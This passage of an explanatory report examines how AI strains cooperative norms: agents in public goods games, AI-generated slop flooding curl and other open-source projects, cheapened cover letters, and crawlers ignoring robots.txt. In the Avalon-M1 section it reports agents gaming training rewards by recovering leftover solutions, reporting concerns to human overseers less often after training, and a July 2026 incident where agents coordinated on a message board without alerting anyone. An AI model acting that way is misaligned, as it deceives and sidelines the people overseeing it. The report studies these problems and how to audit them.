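How the agents enforced cooperation may matter more. People in the earlier experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave. All the models rewarded more often than they punished, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all. Rewards waste less because they only move a token between members, while a punishment destroys four tokens. But in Sugaya and Wolitzky's model of large groups, fines could stop free riding and voluntary rewards failed to.

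Other agents did not benefit from being able to punish. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares people with models of several sizes in a public goods game. The option to punish raised people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered the agents' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size. People who are punished often retaliate in the next round, but the agents showed almost no sign of this. Software had to convert the agents' written answers into numbers, which may have introduced errors. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) included paid sanctions among eight conditions in a simulated market of 18 agents, but mediation performed best.

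### Punishment during the training of Avalon-M1

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) report the clearest case of punishment working among AI agents. They trained a language model to run whole organisations, in which a chief executive and up to eight specialists all use the same model and receive credit for the joint result. At intervals during training, they tested the model in games it was not trained on.

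In a public goods game without punishment, the agents contributed 49% of their tokens after 50 training steps and 81% after 100. Contributions fell to 31% by step 150 and recovered only to 51% by step 200. The agents started each game generously at every stage of training, but from step 150 onwards, 71% of games ended with a round where nobody contributed, compared with 23% at step 100. When the agents could punish one another, they contributed between 94% and 97% of their tokens throughout training.

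Results from another game suggest why cooperation became so fragile. In a stag hunt, hunting the stag brings the largest reward, but only if enough others join in, while hunting a hare brings a smaller, guaranteed reward. No one can gain by exploiting the others, yet the share of agents choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56% during training. In their written reasoning, the agents increasingly mentioned the safety of the guaranteed reward but did not express more self-interest. They seem to have lost confidence in one another, which is the second sense of unravelling.

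Punishment can help with both kinds because it makes defection less profitable and gives each agent a reason to expect the others to contribute. This may explain why contributions stayed near the maximum when punishment was available, even as the agents became more cautious without it. The finding comes from one model in small groups, and it conflicts with the results for the agents that gained nothing from punishment. AI agents can evidently sustain cooperation by punishing one another, but an operator can't assume that a given model will.

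### Whether AI enforcers can keep up

When software checks every act, detections rise with violations. In the example with a gain of 1 and a penalty of 10, catching 10% of violations is enough to remove the incentive to defect, however many violations there are, and the tipping point disappears.

Enforcement works best where checking for violations is as easy as committing them. A server can count each account's requests with about as little work as it takes to receive them. But deciding whether a job application is sincere, or whether a long piece of code contains a hidden flaw, can take far more work than producing the application or the code.

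Errors also increase with the number of acts. If 10,000 participants each act 1,000 times a round, software has to screen ten million acts. Even if it wrongly flags only one honest act in a thousand, it raises about 10,000 false alarms. If people have to confirm each case, the false alarms alone will overwhelm the staff of 20. If the software imposes penalties by itself, thousands of innocent participants will have reason to appeal, and someone has to hear those appeals.

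Zarov and colleagues' own work gives some evidence that a small team can police agents at large scale. During training, their agents found many ways to earn rewards without doing the task properly, such as recovering solutions left in the test environment. The team audited 10,000 to 100,000 sessions every one to three days, using automated checks to look for suspicious commands and large clusters of identical scores. They also reconstructed the work behind the three best results in each environment, and confirmed every finding in the original logs before acting on it.

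The team made 305 fixes to its training environments. Some repaired broken tasks, but others closed a loophole for all later agents, so a single investigation could prevent many violations. This is more efficient than punishing offenders one by one, and it suggests that enforcers can keep up if they use what they learn to change the rules of the system. But the team controlled the whole environment and kept its records where the agents couldn't alter them. A group that shares an open service with strangers' agents has much less control. It is also impossible to tell from the audits how many violations they missed.

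AI agents could help by reporting violations, but Zarov and colleagues found that training made them less likely to do so. In one simulation, agents had the chance to take control from a human committee, and none did. At step 50, at least one agent in every run reported a concern to an independent inspector, but from step 100 onwards, agents did so in at most 7% of runs. In a simulated cyberattack, the share of runs with a report to the human overseers fell from 77% to zero, although the agents still refused to take part. In a third scenario, about a doctored safety report, reporting fell and then recovered. The tests recreate an incident in July 2026 in which agents coordinated over an improvised message board and none alerted a human.

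One possible explanation, from Zarov and colleagues, is that training never rewarded the agents for reporting to outsiders. If so, AI enforcers have the same problem as the enforcers in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, who punish only when they have a reason to. The team plans to try rewarding reports during training. The reward would have to depend on whether a report is correct, because agents rewarded for every report could overwhelm the investigators with false ones.

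## Open-source projects and other norms that relied on effort

Rewarding only correct reports does not deter false ones if they take almost no effort to send. For six years, the developers of curl, a free data-transfer program with perhaps thirty billion installations, paid people who found genuine security flaws. By 2025, AI-written reports of imaginary flaws took up so much of the developers' time that they ended the payments in January 2026.

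curl is open-source software, which means that anyone may read its code, change it and share it. Most such projects also have a norm of open contribution. Anyone may report a bug or propose a change to the code, called a pull request. A maintainer, often a volunteer, reads it and decides whether to merge it into the program. Here cooperation means checking your own work before you ask someone else to read it, and defection means leaving the checking to them.

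The norm used to work well. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, cite a study in which maintainers merged about 85% of 166,884 pull requests made to 291 projects before AI coding tools existed.

### How effort filtered contributions

Producing a plausible change to an open-source project used to take time and some knowledge of the project. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) argues that this effort limited how much maintainers had to review. "Slop" is low-quality material mass-produced with AI, and a DDoS attack disables a server by flooding it with requests.

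Suppose a sender gains 10 if the project accepts a submission, and preparing it takes effort worth 2. Sending it is worthwhile only if the chance of acceptance is above 20%, because 10 times that chance must be more than 2. If an AI agent cuts the effort to 0.05, any chance above 0.5% is enough.

If reading a submission takes reviewers one unit of effort and a good one is worth eight units to the project, submissions are worth reading only while more than one in eight (12.5%) are good. The table shows what happens when submissions rise from 100 to 440 but the number of good ones stays at 40.

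| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 100 | 440 |
| Good submissions | 40 | 40 |
| Share that are good | 40% | 9% |
| Value of the good ones | 320 | 320 |
| Cost of reading everything | 100 | 440 |
| Net benefit to the project | 220 | −120 |

The project is now better off reading no submissions. If it can't tell good submissions from bad ones before reading them, it also shuts out the forty good contributors, even though their work is as good as before.

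The old norm needed little defending because even a selfish sender submitted only changes with at least a 20% chance of acceptance, and the project gained from reading any change with a chance above 12.5%. The two thresholds are equal when a submission takes effort worth 1.25. With less effort than that, some submissions benefit the sender and harm the project. At an effort of 0.05, a sender whose change has a 5% chance of acceptance expects to gain 0.45 by submitting it, while the project expects to lose 0.6 by reading it.

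Effort was a crude filter, though, because it also kept out people with good ideas who couldn't program, and changes with a 12.5% to 20% chance of success, which would have been worth reading. The table assumes that all 340 extra submissions are bad. If 15 of them were good, the benefits would make up for the time the project spent reading everything. Submissions that take less effort therefore do less harm where they also include good work that nobody previously had time to do.

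### curl's bug bounty and what followed

In curl's case, the quality of reports fell first. According to Afroz and colleagues, the share of valid reports dropped from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty. If a valid report were worth only eight reviews, as in the example, that drop would have made reading the reports no longer worthwhile. But a real flaw in software as widely used as curl is worth far more than that, so the developers couldn't simply stop reading.

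Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, tried several other remedies first. The Linux news site LWN reports that he added a form asking senders to declare whether they had used AI. The form worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting that they had used AI. Public shaming helped a little, but banning offenders failed because they could open new accounts the next day.

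Ending the bounty reduced what a sender could gain. But when effort is only 0.05, the benefit has to fall from 10 to 0.25 to restore the 20% threshold. Finding a flaw in a famous program still looks good on a CV, so stopping the payments probably couldn't reduce the benefit that far.

The quality of reports to curl recovered within months. curl went back to HackerOne, its usual reporting platform, in March 2026, and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities returned to about 15%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of a post by Stenberg. When someone asked what curl had done, Stenberg (2026) replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". AI models had become better at finding real flaws. By October, the slop reports were "practically gone", although all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI (Stenberg, 2026, *ignore the slop*).

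The number of reports then became a problem. In *The pressure* (May 2026), Stenberg says that curl was getting more than one security report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024. His newsletter *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* mentions about ten a day. Each report takes hours or days to assess, and the better ones take longer, according to his slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026).

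The 12.5% test doesn't account for this difficulty because it assumes that the project always has time for another worthwhile review. If maintainers have time for only 100 reviews, 440 submissions leave 340 unread, even if every one is good. Defectors can overwhelm a fixed number of investigators in the same way, but here honest and useful reports can use up maintainers' time as quickly as bad ones.

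Since 26 October 2026, curl has therefore asked people to report less serious vulnerabilities in public, where more volunteers can help. Stenberg (2026) concedes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them. Dismissing minor reports wouldn't have worked, because anyone with a genuine vulnerability can appeal and have another organization register it.

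### How widespread the problem is

Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular and mature projects on the code-hosting site GitHub for pull requests that maintainers had marked as AI slop in a title or label. They found 1,786 between July 2024 and July 2026, with five or fewer a month until the middle of 2025.

| Month in which the sender opened it | Pull requests flagged as slop |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | 13 |
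| October 2025 | 50 |
| January 2026 | 62 |
| May 2026 | 342 |
| July 2026 | 335 |

Maintainers merged less than 1% of the pull requests they had labelled slop. The typical flagged pull request changed two files, as in the older study, so a maintainer can't pick out slop by its size and usually has to look at what the change does. The most common reason maintainers gave was a breach of the project's rules on AI (141 cases). In 122 cases the change made no sense to them, and in 117 they said only that it looked AI-generated.

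The flagged pull requests were in 76 of the 10,000 projects, and two projects accounted for 42% of them. The count is a lower limit, since many maintainers presumably close bad submissions without calling them slop. Some of the growth may also come from the word becoming popular. But the concentration suggests that most projects, even well-known ones, have not shared curl's experience in 2025.

*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey in which 234 contributors and maintainers estimated, on average, that about one in four pull requests was low-quality or AI-generated. On projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to one in three. Maintainers of these projects named burnout as their main worry, while those of smaller projects named code quality. The survey question grouped careful AI-assisted work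 with careless work, so the share of bad submissions may be lower. Even at one in four, reading submissions is still well worthwhile for the average project.

Afroz and colleagues see a broader crisis, based on their analysis of more than two million pull requests and issues (bug reports and requests) from 294 widely used projects. They used the trend before 2025 to estimate what would have happened afterwards without widespread AI assistance. The number of pull requests rose in 2025, and the share that maintainers merged fell. For people who contributed only once, that share was 18% below the estimate.

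In this comparison, anything unusual about 2025 counts as an effect of AI, so it's stronger evidence that the decline happened than that AI caused it. It also can't show whether submissions got worse or maintainers got less patient. Both are likely, and if maintainers did get less patient, good one-time contributors are already worse off because of other people's bad work.

### Limits on pull requests and projects that close

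GitHub has given maintainers several ways to reduce the flow of pull requests. In February 2026, it acknowledged in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) that contributions had become easier to create but not to review, and it began letting projects turn pull requests off. In June, it announced in *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) a cap on how many pull requests an outsider can have open in a project at once. Drafts don't count toward the cap, and maintainers can exempt people they trust.

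A cap on pull requests makes contributors choose which changes to submit, even when preparing them takes no effort. Someone with ten possible changes and two places has to leave out the weakest eight, because a poor change would take the place of a better one. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* makes this argument and quotes three maintainers who welcome the cap. One of them, from the AutoGPT project, says it has "helped us want to review pull requests again". GitHub gives no figures for the effect on the number or quality of submissions. curl cut its limit to two in October 2026, after a steep rise in AI-assisted changes that some senders didn't seem to understand.

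The data from Raskin and colleagues suggest that caps will do less than this argument implies. The 1,786 flagged pull requests came from 1,074 authors, most of whom had opened only one, so a cap of two would not have affected them. Quick rejection also weakens a cap, because closing a pull request lets the sender open another. Maintainers closed half of the unmerged pull requests within about six hours, and at that speed a sender capped at two open pull requests could submit seven or eight a day. GitHub admits that a limit within one project doesn't stop anyone from sending changes to hundreds of projects at once, and says it is exploring controls that would.

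Projects have also written their own rules. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) found that some close pull requests automatically, some require approval in advance, and a few no longer accept pull requests at all. Other projects ask contributors to disclose any use of AI. Disclosure rules are easy to write, but they give contributors a reason to hide AI use if admitting it makes rejection more likely. Contributors disclosed AI use at the start in only 14% of the flagged pull requests, and in another 2% after a maintainer asked.

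DEV Community reports that Steve Ruiz, the founder of the drawing program tldraw, began automatically closing all outside pull requests to the project in January 2026, including those people had written by hand, because maintainers could no longer tell the bad AI submissions from the rest. This decision appears in the right-hand column of the table. Flue, a toolkit for building AI agents, also closes every outside pull request, but it turns each one into a bug report or a discussion. MacManus (2026) explains in *PRs NOT Welcome* that Flue's maintainers want to know what people need and would rather have their own agents write the code.

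### Cover letters that no longer tell employers much

Unlike a pull request, which is useful in itself, a cover letter matters to an employer mainly for what it reveals about the applicant. Suppose that a letter tailored to the job takes effort worth 1 for an able applicant and 4 for a less able one, and improves either applicant's prospects by 3. Only the able applicant writes one, so the employer can rely on it as a sign of ability. Economists call such a letter a costly signal. If AI reduces the effort to 0.05 for both, both send tailored letters and the employer can no longer use them to tell the applicants apart.

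*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) tested this with data on coding jobs from Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. The study used a language model to score how closely each proposal matched the job, and click records to measure how long the worker spent on it. Before language models were widely used, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. More tailored proposals also took more effort, and the workers who sent them were more likely to complete the job.

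Afterwards, employers' willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply, and the proposals no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, workers had put less effort into the more tailored ones.

To find out who loses, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market using the earlier data, then removed the proposals, leaving employers with only prices and workers' profiles. In the model, the most able fifth of workers got 19% fewer jobs, and the least able fifth got 14% more. Able workers tended to charge more, and without proposals they could do little to show they were worth it, because profiles and ratings accounted for only about 3% of the differences in ability.

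In this simulation, employers hired weaker workers but paid them 5% less and came out very slightly ahead, while workers as a group lost 4% of their gains from the market. Employers therefore had little reason to repair the filter, even though its failure hurt the best applicants. The simulation gives employers no substitute for the proposals, such as a paid trial, so it probably overstates the lasting damage. But the fall in what employers would pay for a tailored letter appears in real hiring decisions.

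### Useful AI contributions and AI reviewers

Many of the contributions that AI makes possible are good. Some opponents of AI have told Stenberg to ignore all AI-assisted reports, but he answers that real vulnerabilities endanger curl's users no matter who finds them.

*curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, November 2026) describes a scan that curl had requested from Anthropic. The scan reported 45 vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg and the curl team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three weren't bugs and one was completely wrong. So 41 of the 45 reports pointed to something worth fixing, but the team still had to work out how serious each one was. Stenberg thinks AI is still weak at judging this.

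Stenberg's slides quote an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Assessing them at half an hour each would have cost $128,000 in engineers' time, about 400 times as much as the scan.

AI can reduce that work too. Suppose an agent can check all 440 submissions in the table and reject 90% of the bad ones, and each check reduces the project's net benefit by 0.1. The checks subtract 44 in total, maintainers read the remaining 80 submissions, and the project has a net benefit of 196 instead of a loss of 120, which is nearly as good as before the flood. If the agent also rejects a quarter of the good submissions by mistake, the net benefit is still 126, so the project has good reason to use it even though maintainers never properly read the submissions of ten good contributors.

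Three quarters of the maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey already use AI to help vet submissions. Vercel went further with AI SDK, a programming toolkit that had built up more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests by late June 2026. MacManus reports that Vercel set up a team of agents to reproduce bugs, write fixes and review them. Four weeks later, by Vercel's count, the agents were writing 25% to 35% of the changes it merged and closing 70% to 80% of issues.

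These figures measure how much work the agents completed and provide little information about how good the changes were, but they are strong evidence that a project can clear a backlog without turning everyone away. The remaining bottleneck is whatever humans still insist on judging. At Vercel that is mostly the final approval, while at curl it includes deciding whether each flaw is dangerous.

### Senders who mean well

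The computer scientist Donald Knuth has welcomed reports of errors in his books for more than fifty years and checks each one himself. In *Moratorium* (2026), he announced that he would not look at reports sent after 25 November 2026 until he had posted updated lists of the known errors. Readers using AI were sending reports faster than he could read them, and most of the recent ones repeated earlier ones.

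Each reader in this case acted in good faith, following the long-standing norm of reporting real mistakes. But when many people run similar tools on the same text, they find the same mistakes, and only the first report of each one is useful. A sender usually can't see the other reports, and someone else has to read them all. The curl project has the same problem with private vulnerability reports. Public reporting should help because people can check what others have already found.

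Other senders don't know enough to judge their own work. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) says that many can't answer maintainers' questions about the flaws they report. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios that popular projects used to get two or three bug reports a week, and that some now get hundreds at once.

In the example, anyone whose chance of acceptance lies between 0.5% and 12.5% gains by sending a submission that the project would be better off without. Such a person may sincerely believe that the change might help, particularly if an agent has written a confident explanation of it. The effort of preparing a submission used to deter these people without anyone having to accuse them of anything. Appeals to good faith can't replace that effort, because most of these people are already acting in good faith.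 In its disclosure policy, curl instead restores a little of the effort by asking people to spend "a few extra minutes" explaining the problem in their own words.

### Who bears the cost of the new filters

Most of the new filters favour people the maintainers already know. Trusted contributors are exempt from caps, and some projects now require an existing member to vouch for a newcomer. One project in the study by Raskin and colleagues uses a bot that flags new accounts and accounts that have copied an unusual number of projects in a day. Maintainers gave the sender's profile as a reason for flagging or closing 82 pull requests.

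These filters put honest newcomers at a disadvantage, as in Friedman and Resnick's model. Beginners who write their own code probably lose the most, because they have no reputation to show and their mistakes can look like an AI model's.

Most of today's maintainers started as outsiders with a small first contribution, and Afroz and colleagues warn that projects which shut newcomers out will slowly run short of maintainers. It will take years to find out whether they are right, and agents may take over enough of the work to make up for the shortage. In the Linux Foundation survey, most maintainers agreed that AI makes it easier for newcomers to get involved, but more of them said that newcomers now need extra mentoring than said they need less.

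Mentoring has become harder. On a mailing list that Afroz and colleagues studied, one mentor wrote that a beginner's code used to show clearly what the beginner had misunderstood. Code from a language model hides this, and some mentors feel they are now correcting the model for free.

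## Web crawlers and the voluntary rules of robots.txt

Many visitors to public websites are programs. Crawlers, for example, visit pages automatically and copy them, usually so that a search engine can index them. Website owners began giving crawlers instructions in 1994 (Calvano, 2025, *AI Bots and Robots.txt*). They put a text file called robots.txt at the top level of a site and list the pages that crawlers should not visit. The list can apply to all crawlers or to a particular one, such as GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI. The file does not enforce these requests, so a crawler that ignores them still gets the page unless the owner also blocks it at the server.

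### Why most crawlers obeyed

For decades, most large crawlers obeyed robots.txt. Few organisations could afford to copy much of the web, and those that did used known names and addresses, so the detection probability, p, was high, and an owner who caught a crawler misbehaving could block it. The gain from defecting, g, was small because owners mostly listed pages that were useless to a search engine, such as shopping carts and endless calendars.

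Search engines and websites also needed each other. Conroy's *Making AI search smarter* describes a bargain in which a site let a search engine copy its pages in return for visitors who saw its advertisements or bought subscriptions. Conroy was writing for Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of the web and sells tools for blocking crawlers and charging them.

### What AI companies changed

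AI companies collect pages to train models and fetch pages to answer users' questions. In both cases the user may never visit the site. According to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*, TollBit, which sells websites a paywall for bots, found that click-through rates from AI tools to publishers' sites fell from 0.8% in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.27% in the fourth. Search engines now also answer many questions themselves. Conroy cites a Pew study in which people clicked on an ordinary search result 8% of the time when Google showed an AI summary, about half as often as without one.

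Website owners responded by restricting crawlers. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 websites that had supplied common training datasets. In the year from 2023 to 2024, new robots.txt restrictions covered about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used dataset, and about 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted the crawling of 45% of C4.

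TollBit (2025) found that only 3.3% of AI bots' requests violated robots.txt at the end of 2024. Many site owners had already restricted access by then, apparently in response to crawlers that still obeyed the file but no longer sent visitors. These restrictions made disobedience more tempting because they covered the articles and discussions that AI companies most wanted.

Crawlers also use up a site's capacity, whether or not the owner wants payment. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and lets anyone reuse its text, reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (2025) that the bandwidth used to download images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of bots. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic, so a bot's page view produced about three and a half times as much expensive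 traffic as a person's. People tend to read the same popular pages, which Wikimedia can serve from nearby copies, while crawlers also request obscure pages that have to come from its main data centres.

Conroy reports that more than half the crawling by well-behaved bots on Cloudflare's network fetches pages that haven't changed since the last visit. Cloudflare is testing a signal that a page is unchanged, which would let bots skip these useless fetches and save money for both crawler operators and websites.

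TollBit's figures, some of them reported by Digiday, show how quickly crawling and disobedience grew on the sites it monitors.

| | AI visits per 1,000 human visits | AI requests that went against robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| Turn of 2025 | 5 | 3.3% |
| April to June 2025 | 20 | 13.3% |
| October to December 2025 | 32 | 30% |

In March 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, did not expect bots to make up half of web traffic until the end of 2027 (Fortune, 2026). By July, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear reported in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that bots had already passed half. Other measures give lower figures. Deck (2026), in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*, cites an index by the bot analytics company Known Agents that attributes 34% of page views on some 5,000 randomly chosen sites to bots. About 29% of those bot views,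 or roughly a tenth of all page views, were related to AI.

### What could explain the rise in disobedience

The rise from 3.3% to 30% in a year may reflect new restrictions by site owners as well as lower compliance by crawlers. If a crawler never reads robots.txt and owners have disallowed 5% of the pages it requests, 5% of its requests violate the file. If owners later disallow 40% of those pages, the figure rises to 40% even though the crawler's behavior hasn't changed. Owners were adding restrictions quickly in 2025, so this probably explains part of the rise, but how much can't be determined from the percentages alone.

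The mix of bots changed too. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, TollBit recorded about 15% fewer visits by training crawlers, 33% more by bots that fetch pages for live answers and 59% more by bots that index pages for AI search. If each kind had kept ignoring robots.txt at its old rate, the overall rate could have grown by a factor of at most 1.59/0.85, or 1.87, from 13.3% to about 25%. The change in mix among these three kinds therefore can't explain the whole rise to 30%.

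It is also unclear which use of pages is driving the growth in crawling. Crawling for AI training fell on TollBit's network in 2025, but Weiss and colleagues report that it rose from 22% of crawler requests on Cloudflare's network in spring 2025 to 52% in June 2026. The two companies serve different sites and classify bots differently.

Identifying who sent a request is also difficult. A scraper can use the name of a well-known crawler, which makes that crawler appear to ignore robots.txt. It can also pose as a person's browser, so nobody counts it as a bot. TollBit (2026) also lists companies that scrape pages for customers, many of which don't follow robots.txt by default. An AI company could therefore have its own crawler follow robots.txt and buy the disallowed pages from someone else.

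Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers write the rules themselves. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) set up two websites, one that barred all crawlers and one that barred AI crawlers by name, and recorded which crawlers obeyed over six months. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one earlier study that found moderate compliance among AI bots, with impostors responsible for some of the violations, and another that found major AI crawlers generally obeyed. This suggests that the best-known training crawlers still mostly followed the norm while other kinds of bot broke it.

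PPC Land (2026) reports TollBit's latest finding that, in the first half of 2026, about 15% of the AI page fetchers it identified reached forbidden pages on European sites. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier ones because it counts bots rather than requests and covers only one region, so it doesn't mean that disobedience has halved since 2025. ChatGPT-User, the bot that fetches pages for people using ChatGPT, reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had barred it by name. TollBit has a commercial interest in showing that robots.txt fails, because it sells an alternative.

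*Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 0.15% of about a billion requests by four companies' crawlers were for robots.txt itself. The company ScalePost counted these requests over 30 days on just over 50 publishers' properties. The low percentage doesn't show that crawlers ignore the file. A crawler needs to read it only about once a day, and 0.15% of a billion is 1.5 million requests, or nearly 1,000 a day for each property.

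### Whether a user's agent is a crawler

OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to its ChatGPT-User bot, because the bot visits a page only in response to a user's question. PPC Land reports that Perplexity takes the same position and that Google says its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file. Anthropic says that all three of its bots obey robots.txt, including the one that fetches pages for users. TollBit counts a violation when ChatGPT-User opens a page that robots.txt disallows, but OpenAI doesn't accept that the rule applies.

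The operators reasonably argue that a web browser also fetches pages for a person, and nobody expects it to check robots.txt. If someone may read a page, it seems odd to forbid them from having software open and summarise it, particularly if they can't see well or don't know the language. ChatGPT-User also identifies itself by name, so an owner can keep it out. Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, advises owners to block such bots at the server, since most of them ignore robots.txt.

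How convincing the comparison with a browser is depends on what the site owner wanted to protect. If the worry is load, an agent that fetches one page for one person adds no more than that person would have. But Conroy expects agents to search dozens of times to answer a single question. An agent that opens 30 pages where a person would have opened three adds ten times the load, even though a human started it. If the owner depends on advertising, even a single fetch can replace a visit that would have earned revenue. The comparison is therefore much stronger for an agent that opens a page its user chose than for one that decides by itself what to read.

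Operators that crawl sites for training data argue that they have given owners a choice. In a 2024 position paper, OpenAI says it pioneered the use of robots.txt to opt out of AI and calls the file effective for some owners. It also concedes that the file is an incomplete solution, because many creators don't control the sites where their work appears.

### Blocking, puzzles and closed archives

As trust in the file fell, owners switched from blocking particular bots to blocking every bot they hadn't approved. Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, made this change in May 2026. Deck reports that the newspaper's list of permitted bots has more than 60 entries, including three from OpenAI, which pays for a licence. The publisher People Inc. blocks bots at the server. When it began blocking them by default, the number of blocked bots rose from 2,000 to more than 30,000.

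Estimates vary widely on how common such blanket rules are. Known Agents found them on about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) found that 27.2% of the sites it examined bar all bots and another 12.7% bar AI crawlers by name. Zyte sells scraping tools, so its commercial interest is the opposite of TollBit's, but it also examined a different set of sites.

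Blanket rules penalise crawlers that identify themselves honestly. A new search engine or a university's crawler that gives its real name is kept out until someone approves it, while a scraper disguised as a browser may get in. Large companies that use one crawler for several purposes also have an advantage, since few site owners are willing to block Google. Lee and Becker acknowledge in *Your site, your rules* that this encourages new competitors to be evasive. Each side's precautions therefore give the other more reason to stop cooperating.

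Other sites make each visitor's browser solve a small puzzle. Anubis, a free program that the developer Xe Iaso released in 2025 after a crawler overloaded a server, has the browser search for a number that satisfies a mathematical condition. Finding it takes many attempts, but the server can check the answer in one step. If each puzzle takes a second, a reader hardly notices, but a crawler that solves one for each of a million pages needs 278 hours of computing. If computing costs four cents an hour, that comes to about $11, or a thousandth of a cent per page. The puzzle stops crawlers that can't run it, but a company that values the pages would pay that much.

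Archives have lost access too, partly because AI companies can get a site's pages from an archive instead of from the site. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news media standards body IPTC, gives the share of sites that bar each bot. The highest share shown, 41.3%, is for the bot of Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that supplies researchers as well as AI companies. Deck links to a May 2026 report that more than 340 local news outlets were limiting the Internet Archive's access to their journalism. Future historians, who did nothing to provoke the restrictions, will have fewer copies of those articles.

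Blocking can also hurt the site that does it. PPC Land describes a study from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School in which news publishers that barred AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. The drop also appeared in data on human browsing, so the loss of bot visits doesn't fully explain it. Montti (2026), in *Report That Cloudflare AI Bot Blocking Prevents Googlebot From Indexing Sites*, relays an anecdotal claim that blocking AI training bots had also shut out Google's search crawler.

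### Attempts at a new settlement

In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites unless the crawlers paid. Its Pay Per Crawl service let publishers charge for each visit. A year later, Cloudflare was changing the service because the number of visits was a poor measure of value. A crawler might visit a page once and an AI system then cite it in thousands of answers, or a crawler might visit repeatedly without the page ever being used. The replacement, Pay Per Use, bases payments on the use of a page. Ceramic.ai, for example, will pay when a page appears in its search results. Conroy describes this as an experiment with partners such as Ceramic.ai and You.com, which are much smaller than the companies that do most of the crawling.

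How well sites can block scrapers also limits what they can charge. If a scraping company can deliver a page for a tenth of a cent, a site can't charge much more than that for an ordinary page. Large publishers have done better by negotiating. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, but they don't expect licences to replace all the lost revenue. The licences haven't brought readers back either. TollBit found that the click-through rate from AI tools to licensed sites fell from 8.8% to 1.33% during 2025.

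A scheme called Web Bot Auth is meant to stop impostors. A crawler signs each request cryptographically, and the site checks the signature against a key that the crawler's operator has published. Lee and Becker propose that requests passing through other companies' systems should also name the operator behind them. A bot that abuses its access would lose its verified status across Cloudflare's network, which they call "a deterrent with teeth". Sites would again know who runs a crawler, as they did in the search-engine era, but only if the operator wants to be known. A site can confirm that a signed request comes from OpenAI, for example, but can't tell whether an unsigned one comes from a scraper or a person, and Lee and Becker accept that small sources of traffic need privacy.

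Cloudflare also tried to make Google, Apple and Microsoft separate search from training. In July 2026, it announced that from 15 September any customer who blocked training would also block crawlers that combined the two, including Google's. A single site could hardly make that threat, because Google supplies about 88% of referral traffic, but an intermediary acting for many sites could. On the day the rule was due to start, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced an approach shared with the three companies that lets sites refuse training and stay in search results. Rijo's *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (2026) reports that 17% of Cloudflare's sites block training. Their blocks now become a robots.txt rule, which Microsoft plans to honour in its search engine Bing from early 2027. The timing suggests that the threat helped, though the companies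 may have been moving that way already.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has been working on AI preferences for nearly two years. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, reports that its working group has nearly agreed on what counts as AI training and has mostly settled a definition of search, but is still arguing about live answers. On 30 October 2026, an Anthropic employee submitted a simpler proposal, Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. It lets a site owner refuse training by all participating companies with one entry in robots.txt, instead of naming every crawler. Anthropic has begun to support it, and OpenAI plans to do so within months. Google and Microsoft have also committed, but Meta hasn't. The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, but Cooper thinks adoption by the largest companies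 could make it the standard in practice.

Critics quoted by Abu-Fadel object that the proposal treats training as permitted unless the owner refuses, and that the companies haven't promised to stop buying pages from scrapers or using Common Crawl. Compliance with a refusal is also harder to check than compliance with an ordinary robots.txt rule. An owner can see in the server's records that a crawler fetched a forbidden page, but not whether a company trained a model on a page that its crawler was allowed to fetch for search. The chance of detection is therefore close to zero, so compliance depends mostly on how much the companies care about their reputations and on what courts and regulators require. The proposal also doesn't cover pages fetched for live answers, such as those ChatGPT-User fetches.

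## Experiments with many AI agents sharing a resource

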